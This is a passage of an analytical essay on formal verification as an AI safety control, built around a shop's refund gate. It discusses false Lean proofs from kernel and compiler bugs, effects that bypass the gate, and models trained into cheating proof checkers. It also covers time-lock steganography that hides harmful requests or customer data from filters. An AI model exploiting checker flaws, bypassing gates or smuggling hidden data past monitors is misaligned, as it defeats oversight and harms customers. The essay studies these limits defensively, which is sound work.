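Another false proof exploited the compiler instead of the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that the security company found with GPT-5.6. For certain inputs, a Lean function that extracts part of a text should return an empty text by its logical definition, but the compiled code returned the whole text. A proof that used both results could derive a contradiction, and from there prove anything. Anyone who read the proof's list of axioms would have seen an extra entry for trusting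 the compiler. But if the shop compiled its gate from Lean, the compiled code would approve refunds, and no list of axioms would show that it behaved differently from the code in the proof.

How much a kernel bug matters to the shop depends on who writes the proofs. If a well-meaning programmer proves the refund gate correct, an accidental false proof is about as unlikely as in CompCert. If a model writes that proof, the checker has to be reliable against an untrusted author once, before the gate goes into use. In a system that accepts an answer only with a formal proof, the checker has to be reliable against the model every time it answers.

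### Effects that bypass the gate

The containment theorem covers outside effects only if they pass through the gate. This condition is called complete mediation, and a proof about the gate alone can't establish it because the routes around the gate are in software that the proof doesn't describe. Moon and Varshney mention such routes as direct Python calls, calls to code in other languages, and open access to files or the network.

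Suppose the assistant's order-tracking tool runs in the same process as the gate, and a bug in the tool lets text from the model run as code. That code can read the payment key and pay anyone without proposing a refund. The gate's proof is still correct, and the gate's log shows nothing unusual.

Mediation can also fail when one permitted event has two effects. The gate approves a $30 refund and calls the payment service, which pays the customer, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The shop's payment library retries automatically, and the customer receives $60, although pay(order, amount) happened only once in the proof. The shop can prevent the second payment by giving each refund a unique number and using a payment service that ignores repeats.

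The shop can close off many other routes by running the gate in its own process, giving only that process the payment key, and blocking network access for the rest of the assistant. The guarantee then depends on the operating system to keep the processes apart.

### Two refunds at the same time

Moon and Varshney's formal model does not include concurrency, and neither does the refund proof, which processes one action at a time. Suppose the customer paid $80 for order A-1042 and has already received $50. The model proposes two $30 refunds at almost the same moment, and two copies of the gate process them:

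| Event | Recorded refunds | Money sent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copy 1 reads $50 and approves $30 | $50 | $50 |
| Copy 2 reads $50 and approves $30 | $50 | $50 |
| Copy 1 records $80 and pays $30 | $80 | $80 |
| Copy 2 records $80 and pays $30 | $80 | $110 |

Both copies performed the right check, since 50 + 30 = 80, but the customer has received $30 too much. The recorded total is still $80, so an audit that compares only recorded refunds with payments will find nothing wrong. The other invariant, refunded(o) = sent(o), is now false, so comparing the shop's records with its bank statement would reveal the error.

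The induction from the refund proof still holds for any sequence of complete steps, but the running system started a second step before finishing the first, a case the proof doesn't cover. The refund limit is now guaranteed only if the model always waits for one refund to finish before proposing another. If it sends two at once, refunds may exceed the limit. The gate's code hasn't changed, but in Shashank's terms, the rule has gone from enforced to delegated.

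The shop can prevent this with a lock on the order. All copies of the gate must then use the same lock, even on different servers, and the lock becomes part of the trusted base. Alternatively, the shop can write a new proof that covers every way the copies' steps can interleave. That proof is harder, but it doesn't assume that the steps happen one at a time.

### Labels that are wrong from the start

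Noninterference proofs take the initial labels as given. Suppose the shop treats its order database as trusted, and a programmer adds a feature that copies each customer's latest email into the order's notes. The assistant finds a thief's account number in the notes, labeled T, and the gate permits the refund. The system behaved as its theorem requires, because no label changed between the database and the payment.

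A clerk can cause the same problem by pasting part of an email into the instruction box. The software labels the text as trusted because it came from the clerk's account, even though the thief wrote it.

To label a source safely, the shop has to know who can put text into it, not just who owns it. If customers can write in the order notes, even indirectly, the notes should be labeled U. Connecting two systems can change who can write to a source, so the shop needs to review the labels after each new connection, even if the gate and its proof stay the same.

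### Whether better models weaken the guarantee

Moon and Varshney argue that their guarantee depends on the match between the formal specification and the running software, which "does not weaken with model capability". The theorem supports this claim as long as its assumptions are true, because it covers even actions that only a very capable model would think of.

If an assumption is false, the model's ability matters. Let q be the chance that the trusted base has a flaw that some model output could exploit, and r the chance that a particular model finds and uses such a flaw if one exists. The chance of a violation is then

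q × r

Suppose q is 2%. For a weak model with r = 1%, the chance of a violation is 0.02%. For a stronger model with r = 50%, it is 1%, or 50 times as high. The guarantee has become less reliable in practice, although the theorem and the software are the same. But however capable the model becomes, the chance can't exceed 2%. The violation rate measured with today's model can't establish such a ceiling, because that rate is the product of q and r, and a better model may have a much higher r.

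The Lean bugs suggest that r is rising for proof checkers. Models helped find both the compiler bug and the bug fixed in version 4.32.1. Lean later added a test for a kernel bug, based on an exploit that OpenAI's internal models had generated. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) quotes de Moura as saying "This is going to keep happening" in reaction to the Collatz case.

These examples also support Moon and Varshney's reply that such flaws leave an audit trail and have a remedy. People published the bugs, and Lean's developers fixed them. Trail of Bits reports that the memory-safety part of its bug was fixed in about three hours and the rest in five days. Each fix lowers q for everyone who installs it. The developers can also use the same models to search for flaws before an attacker does. They can search with full access to the code, whereas a model inside the shop may see only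 the gate's responses.

Defenders have a harder task in one respect, because they need to find every exploitable flaw and an attacker needs only one. A flaw that is repaired quickly once found may also have been there for a long time. The runtime bug that Claude found through lean-zip had been in every earlier version of Lean. An update also protects only those who install it, as the week-old copy of nanoda showed.

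The dispute has led to a $256 bet in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* (2026) between Max, who works on formal methods and security, and Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms. They are betting on whether, within a year, a flawed AI-generated proof will pass Comparator and survive at least 48 hours of expert attention. The flaw could be in Lean or in the formal statement. Max expects this to happen because training rewards accepted proofs and has repeatedly produced models that cheat. Thomas also expects more bugs and more cheating, but thinks experts will notice quickly. He argues that Lean is finite, which limits the places to hide an exploit, and that people can inspect the exported proof in many ways. For example, writing out the bad definition from the Collatz disproof as ordinary Lean code immediately produces an error.

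The Collatz case is weak evidence for Thomas, because Kumar wasn't trying to fool anyone for long. He published the disproof partly to promote his company, which uses a different, verified checker, and anyone who reviewed the proof could see that it cheated. Training a model to get past both the checker and its reviewers would reward it for hiding the flaw better. Thomas's argument also applies best to a narrow file of proof data. The routes around a refund gate, by contrast, include payment libraries, staff tools and network settings, and the shop may not have a complete list of them.

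A flaw found late also does more harm with actions than with proofs. After finding a kernel bug, people can run a repaired checker on all their stored proofs and withdraw any that fail. The shop can correct its records after a faulty refund, but it may never get the money back. It can limit the loss by setting a separate daily cap on refunds at the payment service, which applies even if the gate approves every proposal.

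## What stays unproved about content and consequences

A customer who paid $80 for order A-1042 and has already received $50 back writes that the last lamp is on its way to the warehouse, though it is still on the customer's desk. The model proposes a $30 refund, the gate confirms that 50 + 30 = 80, and the shop pays. Even if the trusted base has no flaws, the shop has refunded a lamp that was never returned.

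The refund limit rules out one kind of bad refund and leaves the rest to the model. To know what the limit is worth, the shop has to consider the worst thing the gate would permit, whatever the model usually does. For one order, that is a full refund for no reason. If the shop takes 2,000 orders of $80 in a month, a model that refunds every one of them never breaks the limit, and each refund looks normal by itself. Further rules lower the worst case:

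| Rules in force | Most that can go out wrongly in a 30-day month |
| --- | --- |
| Refunds on an order never exceed the payment | $160,000 |
| Also, refunds never exceed $1,000 a day | $30,000 |
| Also, the warehouse must have scanned a returned parcel (100 this month) | $8,000 |

These rules also block refunds that customers are owed. If a faulty batch leads to fifty valid claims of $80 on the same day, the shop can refund only twelve customers under the $1,000 cap, and the other 38 have to wait. A stricter rule limits a good model as well as a bad one, and the shop can't use a proof to decide how strict to be.

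Koomullil measured how many unsafe actions a set of such rules lets through. An agent using GPT-5 tidied files in a sandbox, and a gate checked each proposed action against conditions written in Lean, such as the file being in the right folder and belonging to the right user. GPT-5 almost always ignored planted instructions, so Koomullil inserted 18 unsafe proposals directly into the runs. The gate blocked 12 of them (67%), while a list of forbidden text patterns blocked 5 (28%). Neither blocked any of six legitimate but destructive actions.

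Five of the six proposals that got through were deletions. The rules allowed five deletions and the test included six, so the gate permitted the first five and blocked the last. The other proposal that got through moved a recently changed file. The gate permitted it because the rules checked a file's age before a deletion but not before a move.

Koomullil had predicted a block rate of at least 95% and reports the result as a failure, but notes that no rule forbade the five deletions and that the gate blocked 12 of the other 13 proposals. The theorem held in all 18 cases, since every action that passed satisfied the rules. The 67% therefore measures how well the rules covered what the experimenter considered unsafe. It is a weak guide to how other agents would fare, because the same gate would have scored lower on a test with more small deletions. The six actions that passed show that when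 a gate works, the remaining harm comes from actions its rules allow, some of them harmless one at a time.

### When the text is the effect

The shop can at least limit the amount of a refund, but a reply has no amount to limit. Suppose a customer asks whether a lamp is safe to hang above a bath, the model says it is, and the customer gets an electric shock. The gate would not have stopped that reply, because it permits any text. Moon and Varshney also exclude truthfulness from the scope of their theorem.

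A gate would need facts about lamps to judge the answer about the bath. To judge advice, it would also need facts about the person who asked, such as how their bathroom is wired. Persuasion is even harder to judge, because true statements alone can persuade. A customer who is owed a refund might read that refunds can take six weeks and that most people with this fault are happy with a new bulb. Both statements may be true and still lead the customer to give up a valid claim.

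Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, makes a similar point about misinformation. A genuine photo can mislead out of context, so checking each item for truth isn't enough. The developer also can't know where a chatbot's answer will end up. The recipient may post it online, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger. So it isn't clear whose mind a formal model of the harm would have to describe.

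### Certificates with named assumptions

For plain statements of fact, software can prove part of what matters and record the rest as assumptions, as Koomullil does in Lean. Where a proof needs a judgment that only a model or a person can supply, that judgment appears in the certificate as a named axiom. Lean's list of axioms, which readers of the Riemann proof used to look for gaps, shows which judgments the certificate relies on. Koomullil's certificates use five axioms that no advance in mathematics can remove, including that a model has correctly split an answer into separate claims and that a model has correctly judged whether a document supports or contradicts each claim.

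Suppose the shop's model writes, "You have 60 days to return the lamp, and we pay the postage." The shop's policy allows 30 days and does cover postage. One model splits the reply into its two claims, and another compares each claim with the policy and scores how strongly the policy supports or contradicts it. Ordinary software turns the scores into a label:

| | Low contradiction score | High contradiction score |
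| --- | --- | --- |
| High support score | Supported | Contested |
| Low support score | Unknown | Contradicted |

The software blocks the reply if contradicted and contested claims make up more than 5% of it, or if too few claims have support. Here, half the reply is contradicted, so the customer never receives it. The theorem has the form

(the split is right and the scores are right) ⇒ no reply goes out with more than 5% of its content contradicted by the documents

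Tests can measure how often the assumptions fail. If the split is wrong for 1% of tested replies and the scores for 2%, at most 3% of replies can pass the gate and still break the rule, provided that future replies resemble the tested ones. A change of model invalidates these figures but not the refund proof. Koomullil recommends retesting the scores every month, and whenever the documents or the scoring model change.

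In a pilot, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote short answers to questions that require facts from several passages. Koomullil altered 300 answers so that one claim contradicted the passages, and kept the 264 that a majority of three models judged contradictory. The gate blocked all 264. It also blocked 13 of 203 unaltered answers (6.4%). A gate based on text similarity had to block 26.6% of the unaltered answers to catch every contradiction.

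GPT-5, the scoring model, is responsible for most of the gate's ability to detect altered answers. A simpler gate that used only GPT-5's contradiction scores caught 97.7% of the altered answers and wrongly blocked 4.4% of the others. The full version caught six more contradictions but wrongly blocked four more answers. The Lean proof ensures only that the software applies the thresholds correctly to whatever scores it receives.

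The test was also easier for the gate than real use would be. GPT-5 was one of three models that chose the test cases, so the cases were less likely to include contradictions that GPT-5 overlooks. Koomullil ran the pilot three times and reworded three of the six hypotheses after earlier runs showed that the original versions were false or impossible to meet. The 6.4% figure comes from a setting that requires support for only half of an answer. When the gate required support for 90% of an answer, it wrongly blocked 22.7%.

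Even if the scores are perfect, the certificate covers only whether a reply agrees with the documents. If the shop shortened its return period last week and nobody updated the policy page, a reply that repeats the old period will pass.

### Answers that come from recorded tool calls

Another way to support a factual claim is to record where each value came from. *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (Ren, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about tables and marks an answer as verified only if it follows from recorded tool calls.

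Suppose the shop's owner asks which month had the most refunds. The system first turns the question into a formal goal in Lean. The model calls tools that read the table, and the software running those tools records each result as an axiom. The model can't add these axioms itself. A list prepared in advance defines what the cells mean, for example that the number in the row for May is the total refunded in May. The model then proposes an answer and a proof that the answer follows from the recorded values. If Lean accepts no proof, the system doesn't answer.

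The system correctly answered all 120 questions whose formal goals were prepared in advance. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 114 correctly with the tools but no proofs, and 107 with only the table. Ren altered some tables to contradict what models learned in training, for example by giving Italy's GDP as $50. On two sets of 20 questions about such tables, Sonnet with tools alone followed the table 16 and 18 times, and otherwise gave the real-world answer. With proofs, it followed the table every time. The weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the table every time with tools alone, so the proofs don't help every model follow the table.

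The perfect score on the 120 questions depended on the prepared goals. When the models also had to write the goals, Sonnet answered 84.2% of the questions correctly and Opus 87.5%. Sonnet misformalized only four questions (3.3%) and Opus only two (1.7%). Most of the remaining cases were ambiguous questions or ones the system didn't answer. Misformalization is a fidelity problem. The shop could study its one-line refund rule for weeks, but here a model writes a new specification for every question, and it's possible that nobody reads it.

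The proof also takes the table as given. If staff paid some refunds in cash and never entered them, the system can prove an answer that names the wrong month, even though its records match the incomplete table. Table data also can't determine whether a customer should return a lamp or keep it.

### Bounds on the model itself

One can sometimes calculate how likely a model is to break a rule. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) does this for rules that a program can check by reading a finished response, such as "the response contains none of these email addresses". The method needs the model's probability for every possible next token. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the aim is to add up the probabilities of all responses that obey the rule.

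There are far too many responses to list, so the method explores the likeliest ones first. It starts from an empty text. At each step it takes the most probable text it hasn't dealt with yet. If that text is unfinished, one run of the model gives the probability of every possible next token, and each token produces a new, longer text. If the text is finished, the checking program decides whether it obeys the rule. At any point,

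- the chance of obeying the rule is at least the total probability of the finished responses that obey it
- the chance of obeying the rule is at most 1 minus the total probability of the finished responses that break it

Suppose the shop forbids the word "guaranteed", and somebody analyses the model's reply to "Will this lamp last?" The bounds might develop like this:

| Finished replies that obey | Finished replies that break the rule | Not yet explored | Chance of obeying |
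| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% to 100% |
| 40% | 5% | 55% | 40% to 95% |
| 62% | 14% | 24% | 62% to 86% |

Anyone who stops early still has correct bounds, though wider ones. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method that extends one text at a time can handle every text above a chosen probability in fewer model runs. Drawing random responses is less efficient because likely responses keep coming up, and repeats add no information.

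They call a prompt risky if the model has less than a 90% chance of obeying the rule, so the last row of the table is enough to certify the lamp question as risky. They tested five models with public weights on 300 prompts per task, most of them designed to provoke bad behaviour. On the toxicity task, their method certified 7.6 times as many prompts as risky as random sampling did, with less than a quarter of the model runs. For Gemma-3-12B, it certified 281 prompts as risky and 1 as safe, and left 18 undecided. "Toxic" here means that an automatic classifier gave the response a high score, so how meaningful the bounds are depends on how accurate the classifier is.

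These bounds are much weaker than a guarantee over all outputs. They apply to one model, one prompt and, in these tests, responses of at most 32 tokens. The computation needed grows quickly with response length. A "safe" prompt may still lead to a violation 10% of the time. At that rate, the chance of at least one violation in seven independent replies is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%. The refund limit, by contrast, holds for every model and every customer message.

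A shop that can check replies for a forbidden word can withhold the bad ones. The bounds are more useful for models with public weights, because anyone who downloads such a model can remove the check. Researchers can also use the bounds to test whether a model's written reasoning predicts its answer. In two reasoning models, the reasoning sometimes contained draft code that followed the security rules. In 22% of those cases for one model and 49% for the other, the final answer still had more than a 10% chance of breaking those rules.

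### What an outside filter cannot detect

When no exact rule exists, developers often add a separate filter that tries to recognise harmful prompts or responses. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for some models no efficient filter of this kind can work.

Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that is quick to set up but slow to solve. Take a number n that is the product of two primes, start with a number r, and square it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n. The result is

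r^(2^t) mod n

For n = 77, r = 2 and t = 10, ten squarings give 16. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can instead divide the exponent 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, keep the remainder 4, and compute 2⁴ = 16. Cryptographers assume that with very large primes and millions of squarings, nobody can skip the squarings without knowing the primes.

An attacker who chose the primes can encrypt a harmful request with the puzzle's solution as the key, then hide the encrypted request and the puzzle in an innocent question. A language model makes many random choices when it writes text, and the attacker can use the hidden bits to make those choices instead. If "Hello" and "Hi" are equally likely, for example, "Hello" can stand for 0 and "Hi" for 1. Because the hidden bits look random, a question about lamps written this way looks like any other. The model in the proof recovers the bits from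 the wording, does the squarings, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish this question from a harmless one and must either let both through or reject harmless questions too.

The result assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that the filter is much faster than the model, and that harmless prompts vary enough to leave room for the hidden bits. Ball and colleagues defend the speed assumption by asking why anyone with a trustworthy filter as powerful as the model would still use the untrusted model. They also prove versions for filters with more computing time than the model, but these require the attacker to share a secret key with the model or use the model's public key.

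The biggest limitation is that the model must look for hidden puzzles and obey what it finds. Ball and colleagues accept that this model is contrived but note that attackers have exploited weaknesses that once seemed just as artificial, including one that cost users of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum more than $60 million in 2016. That is a good reason not to promise that a filter will work for every model, but it isn't evidence that filters fail on the models people use today, or an estimate of how often they do.

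A second theorem covers filters that read the model's responses, even filters that run longer than the model. The harm in this case depends on something outside the model and the filter. For example, a model could hide a customer's address as a puzzle in the wording of a polite reply, which becomes harmful only when an accomplice solves the puzzle and reads the address.

Neither theorem contradicts the refund proof, because the gate compares two amounts and doesn't try to recognise a harmful proposal. The shop can also reduce the hidden information a reply can carry by limiting replies to twenty prepared messages. The choice of message can then carry at most about 4.3 bits, so an accomplice would need at least 30 replies to receive a 128-bit secret.

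Ball and colleagues conclude that in some situations the only way to judge the harm of an action is to carry it out. Other researchers aim to calculate the harm in advance.

### Whether a proof can cover effects in the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system with three parts. A world model describes what an AI system's output would cause, a safety specification states which results are acceptable, and a verifier checks the output against both before anyone acts on it. The world model for the shop's refund rule is a few lines of accounting, but the one for the lamp above the bath would have to include electricity, water and the customer.

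Dickson argues that a proof of this kind covers the world model, not the world itself. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that the lander's software had no internal bugs, but nobody proved that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software, so perfect software would leave the other 80%. Nobody has proved that driverless cars won't crash either, although their developers have had large budgets and strong reasons to make them safe.

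The gap is much wider in biology. Dickson argues that predicting what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need data about the body's starting state, and a map of one millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that such proposals would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

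In a comment on Dickson's essay, one reader objects that the proposals address narrower questions, such as whether a DNA synthesizer can produce certain pathogens. A ban on those pathogens is a rule about the machine's output, much like the refund limit, and a gate could enforce it by comparing each order with a list. This narrower rule is far easier to prove, but it doesn't cover a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list.

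Martinez Suñe adds that Dickson is wrong to describe the aim as a failure rate of zero, because the specification can allow a small, stated probability of harm. Dickson had already replied to a version of this objection, saying that rough estimates are reasonable but that a 1% chance of producing a dangerous pathogen is much less interesting than a guarantee against it. A proved bound of 1% is stronger than an estimate from past failures, but only if the world model is right.

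Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, gives the most detailed defence in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argues that a world model can be useful without being exact. It has to be a sound over-approximation, which means that it allows for everything that can really happen, and possibly more. If R is the set of things that can really happen and W the set that the model allows, the argument is

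R ⊆ W, and everything in W is safe ⇒ everything in R is safe

For example, a model might contain only the claim that a machine's temperature stays below 50 degrees. That claim can be true even if nobody can predict the exact temperature, and it is enough to prove that a part with a melting point of 80 degrees won't melt. Such a model also reduces the need for complete data about the starting state, because it can leave unknown quantities unspecified.

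Ammann also wants a monitor to compare the world model's predictions with what happens, and to switch to a more cautious system if they differ. The guarantee depends on the assumption that R ⊆ W, and a monitor can show that this assumption has failed. This answers a critic who says, in a comment on her reply, that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. But monitoring helps only if the warning comes before the harm. A thermometer can give such a warning while a machine heats up, but a customer may follow bad advice months after the conversation ends. For the same reason, Ammann's suggestion to verify a system for a short period and then check it again suits machines better than advice.

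The two sides also disagree about how much AI will help. Ammann expects it to speed up both the proofs and the building of world models. Dickson expected it to help with proofs, but not to supply the missing physics and biology until it was far beyond human experts. The proofs of 2026 support their shared prediction that AI would help with proving, since models now write millions of lines of checked proof. But those proofs are about numbers and programs, which people can define exactly, so they don't settle the disagreement about world models. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but doesn't think this can replace other work on AI safety.

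People are the hardest case for Ammann's approach. In another comment on her reply, a reader asks how anyone could produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. The refund proof over-approximates the language model by allowing for every action, but this works only because the gate comes between the model and the money. Nothing comparable controls what a customer does after reading a reply. If the world model allows for every possible reaction, no reply can be proved harmless. A narrower world model would make such proofs possible, but someone would have to know that no real customer will react in a way it leaves out.
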